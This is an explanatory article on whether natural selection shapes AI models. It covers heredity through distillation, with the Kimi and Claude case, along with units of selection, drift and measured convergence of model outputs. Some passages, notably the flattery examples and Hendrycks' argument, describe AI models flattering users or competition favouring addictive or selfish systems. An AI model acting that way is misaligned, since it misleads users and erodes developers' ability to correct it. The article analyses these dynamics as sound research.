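# Does natural selection act on AI models? Variation, heredity and imitation among competing developers

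## What natural selection requires, and why the question is asked of AI

In natural selection, a trait spreads through a population because individuals with it leave more descendants, who inherit it. Charles Darwin proposed the idea to explain how plants and animals evolve. Some researchers think natural selection also shapes artificial intelligence, because AI models differ from one another, new models inherit traits from old ones, and the models that people use and copy most leave the most successors. Others doubt that AI models have the kind of heritable differences that selection acts on.

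A case from January 2026 shows why the question is awkward. Users noticed that Kimi K2.5, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, sometimes gave its name as Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and several other Chinese firms of using thousands of unauthorised accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them.

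In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how 18 models handled customer-service tasks, looking at habits the tasks did not require, such as checking a booking again before cancelling it. Among models from other companies, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi-K2, was the most similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It scored 82.7% on their index of tool habits, compared with 76.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 83.0% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1. Because resemblance alone does not prove copying, they also ran a controlled experiment. They trained a student model on a teacher's records, and the student's habits moved towards the teacher's and away from those of a model not used in the training.

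This looks like inheritance. A student that takes on a teacher's habits may pass them on to its own successors if it does well. Copying may therefore supply the heredity that selection needs, but it also makes two companies' models more alike, which may reduce the variation that selection also needs. Whether selection acts on AI models depends largely on the sizes of these two effects.

### Lewontin's three conditions

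The usual starting point is *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, so that parents who contribute much to future generations have offspring who do the same.

The last of these asks for slightly the wrong thing. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if height never again makes any difference to anyone's number of offspring. It is the trait that has to be heritable, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out, and Lewontin's later wording fits this. The corrected conditions are:

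1. Variation: members of the population differ in some trait.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble the population at large.
3. Fitness differences tied to the trait: individuals with one version of it leave more descendants than individuals with another.

Lewontin retold an experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules in a tube with an enzyme that copies them. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. At those rates, ordinary RNA doubles ten times in 41 minutes and the mutant more than twenty, so the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA grows about 1,400-fold. Removing the conditions for natural selection one at a time shows what each contributes.

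- Start with ordinary RNA only, and suppose that copying never goes wrong. Every molecule doubles every 4.1 minutes. After an hour there is far more RNA, all of the same kind as before.
- Keep both kinds, but suppose that a copy of a resistant molecule is no likelier to be resistant than a copy of any other. The resistant molecules still leave more copies. The mixture does not become more resistant, because the copies keep nothing of what made their parents succeed.
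- Keep both kinds and faithful copying, but leave out the chemical. Both kinds then double every 1.0 minute, as the real ones did. Their shares stay where they started, apart from drift, which is change due to chance alone.

Natural selection does not require living things. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, and remarked that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. Selection does not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can eat, selection still occurs when one divides faster than the other. Anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits is a candidate for selection, so one can apply the same test to firms, ideas or software.

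Godfrey-Smith notes that new variants need not arise at random, and that it makes no theoretical difference whether a human does the choosing. Biologists treat selection by a breeder and selection by a drought as the same kind of process. So the fact that engineers decide what gets built does not by itself rule out selection among AI models. It does weaken the case, because when new variants already tend to be useful, selection may still happen but explains less of the result.

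There can also be too much variation. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats Lewontin's recipe as one instance of a wider process and includes a limit on how fast variation may arise. Offspring that differ from their parents without limit are in the same position as the RNA without heredity.

### How a model is made, and what it could inherit

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and software agents, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. In the first and largest stage of training, a developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts enormous quantities of text well. The resulting base model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Before release, the developer turns it into an assistant or agent through post-training, which shows it good answers and rewards it for tasks done well. The third-party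 research notes *Kimi K3* list three post-training steps for that model, which Moonshot released in July 2026: training on example answers, training nine specialist models by reward, and combining what several teacher models had learned into one model.

A model's recipe is the set of choices behind it (architecture, data, training methods and their settings). One company can adopt another's recipe without obtaining the model's weights, for instance by reading a paper or hiring someone who knows the recipe.

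Some companies offer a model only as a service and keep its weights private. Others publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called open-weight. Open-weight models can perform nearly as well as the best closed ones. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3, which is open-weight, scored 57 on an index of economically useful tasks, while the best closed models scored 60 and 59. A model made by altering the weights of an existing one, whether by training it further on new data (fine-tuning), compressing it or merging it with another, is called a derivative, and it is usually very clear which models it came from.

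Distillation is harder to trace. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Some methods need the teacher's internal numbers or output probabilities, but others need only the text it writes, so they also work on closed models. This has led to a dispute over intellectual property in which the White House has taken a side (Ruwitch, 2026, *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft*).

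A student model counts as its teacher's offspring only if it resembles the teacher more than it resembles models in general, and models already resemble one another a great deal. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) reports how close in meaning two students' answers were to their teacher's, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Training on the teacher's text raised the score from 0.788 to 0.862 for a student from the Qwen family and from 0.814 to 0.874 for one from the Llama family. Both gained by a similar amount, but most of the resemblance was there before training, so the final scores alone would greatly overstate the teacher's influence.

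The answer can also differ from trait to trait, so the question is only definite if it names one. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examines a known case of inheritance, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the teacher and a smaller programming model the student. The student took on the teacher's full vocabulary of actions but spread its choices over them less widely. Kimi K3's relation to Claude is less clear, because outsiders do not know for certain what went into its training. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a set of experiments from July 2026, found that Kimi gave its name as Claude in 4 of 10 runs. (Three days later it no longer did so, perhaps because Moonshot had fixed it.) In tests of honesty under temptation it behaved much like Claude, but so did OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so the similarity is not evidence of a particular parent. Kimi did not take on Claude's voice,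 since a turn of phrase that opened 88% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's honest answers appeared in only 11% of Kimi's.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, uses these terms to state the evolutionary comparison exactly. The organism is a finished model with its weights frozen. Fine-tuning, distillation and the training of a next generation are reproduction, and changes to architecture, data or training method are mutations. Weight updates within one training run correspond to the growth of a single animal, not to evolution. Dalla Riva proves that models form a Darwinian population if successors inherit substantial structure from their parents, if lineages vary, and if success in use makes developers more likely to keep a lineage or build on it.

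The proof is close to a restatement of Lewontin, and its conclusion applies to AI models only if they meet the conditions it assumes. Dalla Riva's experiments use a tiny model trained on a few books, which is a reasonable way to check the mathematics but provides little evidence about whether commercial models meet those conditions.

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues, by contrast, that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, because many models are monolithic and cannot generate variation. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A single model does not produce slightly different offspring, but Dalla Riva's population consists of many models, and they vary because developers make them differently. One has to measure how much they vary and how much of that variation their successors keep.

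### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders have long had a formula for how much change to expect from selection:

$$R = h^2 S$$

S is the selection differential, the strength of selection: how far the average of the chosen parents lies from the average of the whole population. R is the response, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The heritability h² is the fraction of the parents' advantage that shows up in their offspring. (The square is a historical notation; treat h² as a single number, usually between 0 and 1.)

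LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* gives figures from a long-running Illinois experiment on the oil content of corn. In 1897 the average was 4.78%. The breeders chose 24 plants that averaged 5.2%, so the parents' advantage (S) was 0.42. Their offspring averaged 5.1%, so the gain in the next generation (R) was 0.32. R divided by S gives a heritability of about 0.76, meaning the offspring kept about three quarters of their parents' advantage. If heritability had been zero, the offspring would have averaged 4.78% again, however carefully the breeders chose the parents. Small gains like this one, repeated for a century, raised the high-oil line to 22.1%.

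For AI models, S would be the difference in some trait, such as answer length or tendency to flatter, between the models that go on to have successors and the market as a whole. Heritability would be the share of that difference that the successors keep. Estimating it doesn't require genes. The estimate is the slope of the line fitted to a plot of each descendant's value against its parent's.

The equation doesn't account for biased inheritance, and inheritance is where AI is most unusual. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter from Godfrey-Smith's textbook on the philosophy of biology, uses a case like this to show that Lewontin's conditions do not guarantee change. A population starts with two large individuals and two small ones. One large individual has two large offspring, and the other has one small one. One small individual has one small offspring, and the other has none. Size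 varies, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and large individuals reproduce more. Yet the new generation again has two large and two small individuals, because a shift from large to small in inheritance cancels the effect of selection.

Such a slide is unusual in biology but may be normal in AI, since a developer who dislikes some habit of the last model will try to train it out of the next. The simple form of the breeder's equation has no term for this guided change. The Price equation does, because it splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to unequal numbers of descendants and a part due to differences between parents and their descendants.

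### What hangs on the answer

If selection acts on AI models, traits that nobody chose may spread because they help models get used or copied. Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, gives the example of the algorithms that recommend videos and posts. Companies kept and refined the ones that held people's attention and dropped the ones that did not, so the survivors were the addictive ones. One can object that the companies did choose something here, namely attention. True, but they could choose attention without ever choosing addiction, and that is how an unwanted trait gets a free ride. (Hendrycks goes on to the stronger and more disputed claim that competition will favour selfish AI systems.)

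If selection does not act on AI models, or acts only weakly, their traits are the ones developers put in or failed to notice, and each company can correct faults in its own models through better design and testing. If selection acts strongly, that would not be enough, because a developer that removed a fault users liked would lose them to a developer that left it in. The fault would persist in the market until someone changed the market's incentives.

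The speed and direction of change also depend on how a population adapts. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares idealised populations mathematically. A population that adapts by selection alone can take arbitrarily long if well-suited individuals are rare at the start, while one whose members learn and pass on what they learned need not wait for them. A developer who studies last year's model and fixes its faults in the next is closer to the second kind. The paper also considers individuals that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. This is faster still, but if the criterion for "best" is wrong, a wider search only brings the population to the wrong result sooner.

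*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers systems that design their own successors. The traits of later systems would then depend partly on how well earlier systems had spread their descendants. At least at first, people would still decide which systems get computing power, and so which lineages grow.

The test has five steps. The first is to choose the population and define what counts as an individual, a parent and a descendant. The second is to measure how much the members differ in a given trait. The third is to trace how that trait passes between them, through modified weights, distillation, published methods and staff who change employers. The fourth is to separate the change that occurs because some members leave more descendants than others from the change that developers made on purpose. The fifth is to determine whether companies copy one another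 so fast that too little variation remains for selection to act on.

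## Choosing the population: what counts as an individual and a parent

Suppose two companies each run 10,000 copies of a chatbot, and only one of the chatbots flatters its users, who enjoy it. A month later the flattering chatbot runs in 30,000 copies and the other still in 10,000, so the share of running copies that flatter has risen from 50% to 75%. If each running copy counts as an individual, flattery has spread because its bearers multiplied, but if each model does, the population hasn't changed, because there are still two models and neither has a successor yet.

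Neither count is wrong. But we can't say whether selection acts on AI until we define what the members of the population are and what makes one the parent of another. There are at least five candidates.

| Individual | Rough number | Generation time | Parent | Descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | About 1.9 million on one public site | Days to months | The file whose weights someone modified | A fine-tuned, compressed or merged version |
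| Named model line (Claude, Kimi) | A dozen or so at the frontier | About six months between major releases | The previous release, plus any outside teacher | The next release, or another company's student |
| Running copy | 10,000 in one project, probably millions in all | Minutes to days | The file it loads, or an agent that launched it | Any further copy that it launches |
| Recipe | A dozen or so complete ones at the frontier, thousands of separate methods | Months | The recipe a developer revised or copied | A recipe that keeps most of the same choices |
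| Company | About a dozen at the frontier | Years | The company its founders left | A company its former staff found |

The file count comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which found 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Kimi K3 came six months after Kimi K2.5. The other entries are estimates, and some could be several times too high or too low.

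Lo and Zhao treat each running instance as an individual, which suits their question of what happens to a lineage when a fault in its shared weights or hardware disables many copies at once. Dalla Riva instead treats each finished model as an individual, which suits questions about what one model passes on to the next.

### Replicators, interactors and routines

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that selection ultimately works on replicators, things of which copies get made. Genes are the main example, because copies of them carry on after the body dies. The philosopher David Hull replied in 1980 that Dawkins had given replicators two roles, producing copies of themselves and influencing their own survival, which different things can fill. Hull kept the word "replicator" for whatever passes on its structure through copying, and used "interactor" for whatever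 interacts with the environment and succeeds or fails as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* uses the individual deer as its example of an interactor.

Some of the five candidates are therefore compatible, because they play different roles in the same process. A weight file is a replicator, and its copies are very exact. The running assistant is an interactor, because users meet it and either keep using it or abandon it. A company is also an interactor, on a larger scale, because it competes for customers, staff and chips.

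Economists have divided up the firm in a similar way. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated a firm's routines as its heritable part. Routines are the firm's regular ways of doing things, from making a product to deciding how much to spend on research. A firm whose routines suit the market earns more and expands, so those routines come to govern more of the industry even though the firm has no offspring. A firm that does badly looks for new routines or imitates another firm's. In these terms, a recipe for making models is a bundle of routines carried by the company.

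However, companies tend to adopt single methods, such as a particular way of rewarding a model during post-training, and seldom a whole recipe. Similarly, the Encyclopedia of Life Sciences' *Selection* (2001) rates the fidelity of inheritance as very high for genes but low for genotypes, the complete sets of genes that individuals carry, because sexual reproduction breaks the sets up. Following single methods will probably reveal more about whether training practices are heritable than comparing whole recipes will.

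### What makes something a parent

A grove of quaking aspen can look like hundreds of trees and still have one root system. Some biologists count such a grove as a single individual because its trunks are genetically almost identical. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, rejects the rule that a new individual must be genetically new. Under that rule, a bacterium that divided without mutating would not have reproduced, yet bacteria plainly evolve. Duplicates can be separate individuals if we can tell which came from which and roughly where one ends and the next begins. So we can count 10,000 running copies of one file as 10,000 individuals.

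A parent does not have to contribute any material either. A retrovirus such as HIV causes the infected cell to build new virus particles, which contain no matter from the old one. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction and counts it as true reproduction. He is much more doubtful about prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease. A prion makes other proteins of the same kind misfold as it has, but those proteins already existed, so the prion passes on only its shape.

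Distillation is often more like the prion than the virus. The Qwen and Llama students described earlier were already working models before they were trained on their teacher's text, so the teacher only changed some of their traits.

One way to handle this is to allow a model more than one kind of parent. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name with his replies, discusses a bacterium whose genome was built in a laboratory. Godfrey-Smith commented that it had a formal parent and a material parent. If a developer fine-tuned a Qwen model on Claude's answers, Qwen would be the material parent, because the new model's weights began as Qwen's, and Claude would be the formal parent. Which parent matters depends on the trait. The new model's knowledge of chemistry would come mostly from Qwen,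 and its habit of checking a booking twice might come from Claude.

### Scoring the candidates

Godfrey-Smith calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population, and places such populations on a range from paradigm cases to marginal ones. Four of the parameters he uses to place them are especially useful here. Dennett and colleagues explain that a low value on each causes a different kind of problem.

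Fidelity of heredity is how reliably offspring resemble their parents. When it is very low, improvements are lost faster than they accumulate. Abundance of variation is how much there is to select from. Continuity is the degree to which similar individuals have similar fitness. Without it, a population gets stuck, because no path of small steps leads to anything better. The last parameter is how far differences in reproduction depend on intrinsic character, or what the individuals themselves are like. A plant may leave more seedlings because its roots go deeper, which is an intrinsic cause, or because a falling rock missed it, which is luck. If reproductive differences are due only to luck, the population changes only by drift.

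The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Individual | Fidelity | Variation | Continuity | Dependence on intrinsic character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | High | High | High | Medium |
| Named model line | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Running copy | Nearly perfect | None among copies of one file | Nothing to compare among identical copies | None among copies of one file |
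| Recipe | Medium, higher for single methods | Medium | Low to medium | Fairly high |
| Company | Low | High | Low | Medium |

Weight files come closest to the paradigm. Fine-tuning usually preserves most of the parent's abilities, and a small change to the weights usually makes a small change in behaviour. Weight files score lower on intrinsic character because people also choose a model to build on for its licence or its maker's reputation.

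*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that reproductive competition is a core attribute of paradigm cases, meaning that one member's success should come partly at the expense of another's. The paper is about biological populations, but applying the criterion to AI changes the ranking. Uploading another derivative to Hugging Face takes nothing from the others, whereas running copies compete for chips and commercial models compete for users. Selection can happen without such competition, as with the bacteria in ample broth, but weight files are further from a paradigm case than the table suggests.

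Recipes score well on intrinsic character because engineers mostly adopt a method when tests show it works. They score worse on continuity because two methods that each help may fail when combined.

Companies are the weakest candidates for individuals, because their success depends heavily on money, access to chips and the law, and they hardly reproduce. The founding of Anthropic by people who had left OpenAI is about as close as the industry comes to reproduction. Godfrey-Smith regards groups that only grow or persist as marginal cases. Abrantes, in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*, suggests counting persistence as a form of reproduction for cultural groups. This seems unhelpful for AI companies, because each company would then be its own offspring, and heredity would mean only that companies change slowly.

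Companies also pick up traits from rivals that are not their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* points out that learning from non-parents allows a trait to spread even though it lowers the fitness of those who have it. For example, selling below cost could spread through an industry as companies copied each other, even if the companies that did it went bankrupt more often than the rest.

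In *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, a summary of a 2014 meeting, Godfrey-Smith proposes further scales for culture, which he considers more Darwinian when people understand little of what they are copying, no central authority directs change, and change comes in small steps. Frontier AI does not fit these conditions well, because a few companies make the decisions, their engineers understand at least part of what they are doing, and a new release can be a large jump. The many people making small changes to open models fit better. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich use the same framework to argue that intelligent direction makes AI development less Darwinian.

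For behavioural traits such as flattery, the most useful individual is a released model, either a new version in a commercial line or a derivative that someone has uploaded. A released model lasts long enough to measure, differs from its competitors, and can have successors that differ from it. For training practices, it is better to treat each method as the individual.

### Why population size matters

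In a small population, luck can outweigh fitness. The Moran model, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958, quantifies this effect. At each step, one member of a population of N copies itself, and the copy replaces a member picked at random. Fitter members are more likely to copy themselves.

Now give a single member a new variant with relative fitness r. If r is 1.02, that member is 2% likelier to make the next copy than any other given member. Sooner or later the variant either dies out or takes over the whole population. The probability that it takes over is

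$$\rho = \frac{1 - 1/r}{1 - 1/r^N}$$

For a neutral variant, one with no effect on fitness, the probability is 1/N, because every member of the population is equally likely to become the ancestor of all later members.

Take N = 10 and r = 1.02. The top of the fraction is 1 − 1/1.02, or 0.0196. Since 1.02 multiplied by itself ten times is 1.219, the bottom is 1 − 1/1.219, or 0.180. Dividing gives 10.9%, compared with 10% for a neutral variant. The same calculation for other cases gives:

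| Population | 2% fitter | Neutral | 2% less fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.1% | About 1 in 29 billion |

In the population of ten, a slightly harmful variant is nearly as likely to take over as a slightly useful one. In the population of 1,000, the useful variant still usually dies out, but it is about twenty times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and the harmful variant has almost no chance of doing so.

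The frontier of AI has about a dozen developers, so it is much more like the population of ten. In the model, a "death" is a developer dropping its own method, and a "birth" is the same developer adopting a rival's. With twelve developers, a method that others are 2% likelier to copy becomes universal 9.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a neutral one. It would need an advantage of about 16% to double the neutral chance. A practice shared by all the leading developers is therefore weak evidence that the practice helped anyone.

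However, r measures an advantage in getting copied, not in quality. If engineers can measure that a method makes models 2% more accurate, every developer may adopt it within months, and r is then far above 1.02. Drift matters most for traits that nobody measures, such as a pet phrase or a slight tendency to agree with the user. These traits are the most likely to spread without anyone having chosen them, and in a population of a dozen they may spread by luck alone.

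Drift also reduces variation. In the Moran model, the chance that two randomly drawn members differ in a neutral trait is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 2/N² at each step, where N is the population size. Twelve replacements among twelve developers therefore remove about 15% of the variation, while 1,000 replacements in a population of 1,000 remove 0.2%.

Selection roughly outweighs drift when a variant's advantage is larger than 1/N, where N is the number of individuals that could realistically become parents. That threshold is about 8% for a dozen developers. For open models it would be less than a millionth if all 1.86 million counted, but most never become parents. In an IBM family that Laufer and colleagues mapped, only two of the base model's eighteen children had children of their own. If a few popular base models produce most of the next generation, a population of millions drifts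 as much as a far smaller one.

### When a descendant has several parents

Having two parents is no obstacle to natural selection, as every sexually reproducing species shows. A merged model can be an equally clear case if its maker records the ingredients and their proportions. Descent then forms a network instead of a tree, and it no longer makes sense to ask which single branch a model belongs to. (Laufer and colleagues left merges out when they measured family resemblance, so that no model had more than one parent.)

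*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) shows how to measure fitness in such a network. Nettle imagines singers who each learn from five singers of the previous generation. A singer's fitness is the number of singers in the next generation who learn from them. This measure works only if influence runs one way and we can tell who influenced whom and how strongly.

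Parent models can influence a new model to different degrees, which is a serious difficulty in the case of AI. Suppose models A, B and C flatter in 50%, 20% and 20% of conversations, an average of 30%. A developer trains a new model on answers from all three, taking 60% of the text from A, 30% from B and 10% from C. The new model flatters in 30% of conversations and is the only member of the next generation.

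- If parentage follows the amount of text, the parents' weighted average is 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 38%. Selection raised flattery by 8 points, and a change between parents and offspring took the 8 points away again.
- If the three teachers had equal influence, the parents' average is 30%. There was no selection on flattery and no change in transmission.

So the same facts are compatible with no selection and with strong selection whose effects a developer removed through training. Outsiders rarely know how much of the text came from each source. Even the developer knows only these proportions, which don't reliably show each source's influence because a small amount of text can have a large effect.

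Having several parents can also reduce variation. If every new model took the average of its teachers' traits, and developers chose teachers at random, the variance would fall in one generation to half with two teachers and to a fifth with five. Sexual species avoid this because genes do not blend, so a gene with no visible effect in one generation can have one in the next. Models trained on answers from several teachers may or may not blend those teachers' traits, so each trait needs to be tested separately.

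Two-way influence causes a different problem. If Anthropic and OpenAI learned from each other's methods, neither company would be the other's ancestor. For the parallel case in music, Nettle discusses counting performances of a song instead of singers, since a later performance cannot affect an earlier one. The same is true of dated model releases. The drawback, he points out, is that the singers become part of the environment, so the result is no longer about them. An analysis of releases likewise treats companies as part of the environment.

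Dalla Riva notes that text written by models enters the training data of later ones, so a new base model may be influenced slightly by every popular chatbot of the past few years. Nettle quotes Godfrey-Smith's view that when there are so many parents, there are really no parents at all.

Whether a method has a single parent also depends on how developers imitate. As Abrantes explains, Godfrey-Smith compares several rules for copying behaviour. If everyone imitates their most successful neighbour, each new instance of a behaviour has one parent, and successful behaviours start lineages. If everyone copies whatever is most common, no instance has a single parent. So a developer extends a lineage when it adopts the leader's method, but not when it follows general industry practice. Abrantes replies that copying the common behaviour can still help selection between groups, because it makes members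 of the same group alike and groups different from one another. Companies whose engineers all follow house practice could be an example, though there are doubts about whether companies reproduce.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to change the unit partway through an argument. Lewontin's conditions have to hold together in one population. AI models do vary a great deal if one counts a million derivatives, running copies are almost perfect, and unsuccessful companies do disappear, but these facts concern three different populations and don't show that natural selection acts on AI. A change of unit is harmless only if one checks all the conditions again for the new unit.

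One version of this mistake is to treat training as selection among models, although Dalla Riva compares it to the growth of a single organism. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares evolutionary forces to the choices by developers, consumers and regulators that determine which models people use, ban or copy. If a model becomes more flattering during training, that does not show whether flattering models leave more successors.

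Another mistake is to count copies of one file as evidence of heredity between generations. Ten thousand agents running the same weights behave alike, but heredity means that differences between parents reappear in their offspring, and here the parents do not differ. On a plot of offspring against parents, all the copies would have the same parental value, so no slope could be fitted. Perfect copying can even end evolution, as it does in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) when a lineage sets its mutation rate to zero. Estimating heredity between generations of models requires several parent models that differ in the trait, and new models made from each. All the running copies of any one model count as a single observation.

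## Measuring how much AI models differ

Selection can move a population only as far as its members differ. For a trait that follows a bell curve, breeders write the selection differential S, the parents' advantage over the average, as

$$S = i\sigma$$

Here σ, the standard deviation, is roughly how far a typical member lies from the average, and i measures how selective the breeder is. Taking only the top fifth as parents makes i about 1.4. Suppose AI models flatter their users in 30% of conversations on average, and only the most flattering fifth have successors. The parents average 44% if the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, but only 31.4% if it is 1 point, so in the second case even perfect inheritance would barely change the next generation.

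Models can be almost identical in one trait and far apart in another, so researchers have to measure each trait separately rather than rely on a single figure. A raw measurement means little without a noise floor and a baseline to compare it with.

The noise floor is the difference that appears between two measurements of the same model. Models answer partly at random. If two models both cheat on exactly 10% of tasks, and a tester gives each of them 20 tasks, chance alone will often put their scores 10 points apart. In general,

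$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} = \sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

so even a population of identical models would seem to vary. Only the true part can pass to successors.

The baseline is how similar the answers would be even if the models had not converged. Nearly every model will say that the capital of France is Paris, but nearly every person will too, so this agreement doesn't show that models have converged. The most useful baseline is usually how much a group of people agree when they answer the same question.

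### Name a tree

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than twenty developers, eight times each. The models had to reply with one word. For trees, 95% of the answers were "oak". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Agreement was weaker in categories with no obvious example, such as virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up 23% of the total.

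How common a word is does not explain the models' choices in any simple way. Their favourite answer was a more common word than all the other answers given in only 14 of the 96 categories. Of the 828 vegetables named, for example, 92% were "carrot" and only 4 were "potato", although "potato" is the more common word.

To score each model, Parikh compares its answers with those of all the others. The surprisal of an answer a is

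$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V}$$

where n is how often the other models gave that answer, N is how many answers they gave in that category, and V is the number of different answers. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 trees, of which 790 were oaks, and the list contains ten different trees. Saying "oak" then scores −log₂(791/842), or 0.09 bits. Naming a tree that no other model named scores −log₂(1/842), or 9.7 bits. Each extra bit means that the rest of the field is half as likely to give the answer.

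A model's score is its average over all its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's small model Phi-4 scored highest, at 5.30. The field gives a typical Opus 4.5 answer roughly half the time and a typical Phi-4 answer about one time in forty. Phi-4 is an outlier, as the next-highest score was 3.68.

| Type of model | Number | Average surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for a persona or by hobbyists | 6 | 2.50 |
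| Small open models | 11 | 2.33 |
| Search-based | 1 | 2.03 |
| Chinese laboratories | 27 | 1.59 |
| Business-oriented | 7 | 1.56 |
| US frontier laboratories | 53 | 1.54 |

The averages for Chinese and American models differ by only 0.05 bits, far less than models differ within either group. The large gap is between mainstream assistants and models with light or unusual post-training.

These scores are fairly reliable. When Parikh split the categories into random halves, the rankings from the two halves typically correlated at 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. Parikh also repeated some prompts after up to three months and found that the field's answers had changed by 0.031 bits per category. Two random halves of the same runs differed by 0.028 bits, so nearly all the measured change was noise.

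However, the score mixes how unusual a model's favourite answer is with how often the model strays from it. When asked for a cheese, Claude Fable 5 named gouda eight times out of eight, while most models say cheddar. WizardLM-2, an older model popular with the community, scored 3.04 bits because its answers were scattered. When Parikh asked for each model's most likely answer instead of a random draw, WizardLM-2's score fell to 0.94 bits, the most conventional of all. Nearly half the services, including those for every Claude model, ignored this request, so the check works for only some models. It is better for a study of inheritance to record the two traits separately, because a successor might inherit one without the other.

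### Where the common answers come from

A few developers publish copies of a model from different stages of its training. Parikh tested four such series, three of which included the intermediate stages. In all three, the model moved furthest towards the common answers during supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example answers. OLMo 3.1 32B, for example, went from 5.88 bits as a base model to 2.44 after fine-tuning, and the share of its answers that matched the field's most common answer rose from 23% to 54%. Later stages lowered the figure only slightly further, to 2.15 bits.

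Part of this step is learning to answer questions, which base models do badly, so Parikh also checked which of the field's top answers each base model assigned the highest probability. That answer was already the field's favourite in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise this share. The preference is therefore mostly present before post-training, and post-training makes the model's answers reflect it more consistently.

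If two companies' base models independently learn from much the same text to favour oaks, their assistants will agree even if neither company copied the other. This agreement is more like the effect of a shared environment than of heredity, as when two plants grow tall in the same rich soil.

Post-training can also undo the agreement. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made its models V3-0324 and V3.2 from the same base. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits, which is fairly ordinary, while V3.2 scored 3.23 bits, the third highest in the census. One developer can therefore add a good deal of variation in this trait by changing its post-training.

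### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

One-word answers are a narrow test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto or a product description. Each model answered each request 50 times. They compared the answers with software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scores a pair of texts near 1 if their lists are close. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. They reported that answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

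Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They obtained 2,150 of the original study's answers about time, from 43 models, and had a language model label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. They found one dominant idea and many rare ones, with no second cluster. Jiang and colleagues now more cautiously describe two regions that stand out in a two-dimensional plot.

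In one sense the correction makes the models look more alike. To express this in a single figure, Schaeffer and colleagues use the effective number of ideas,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

where each p is the share of answers with a given idea. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy, a measure of how hard the next answer is to guess. If all ideas are equally common, the formula simply counts them.

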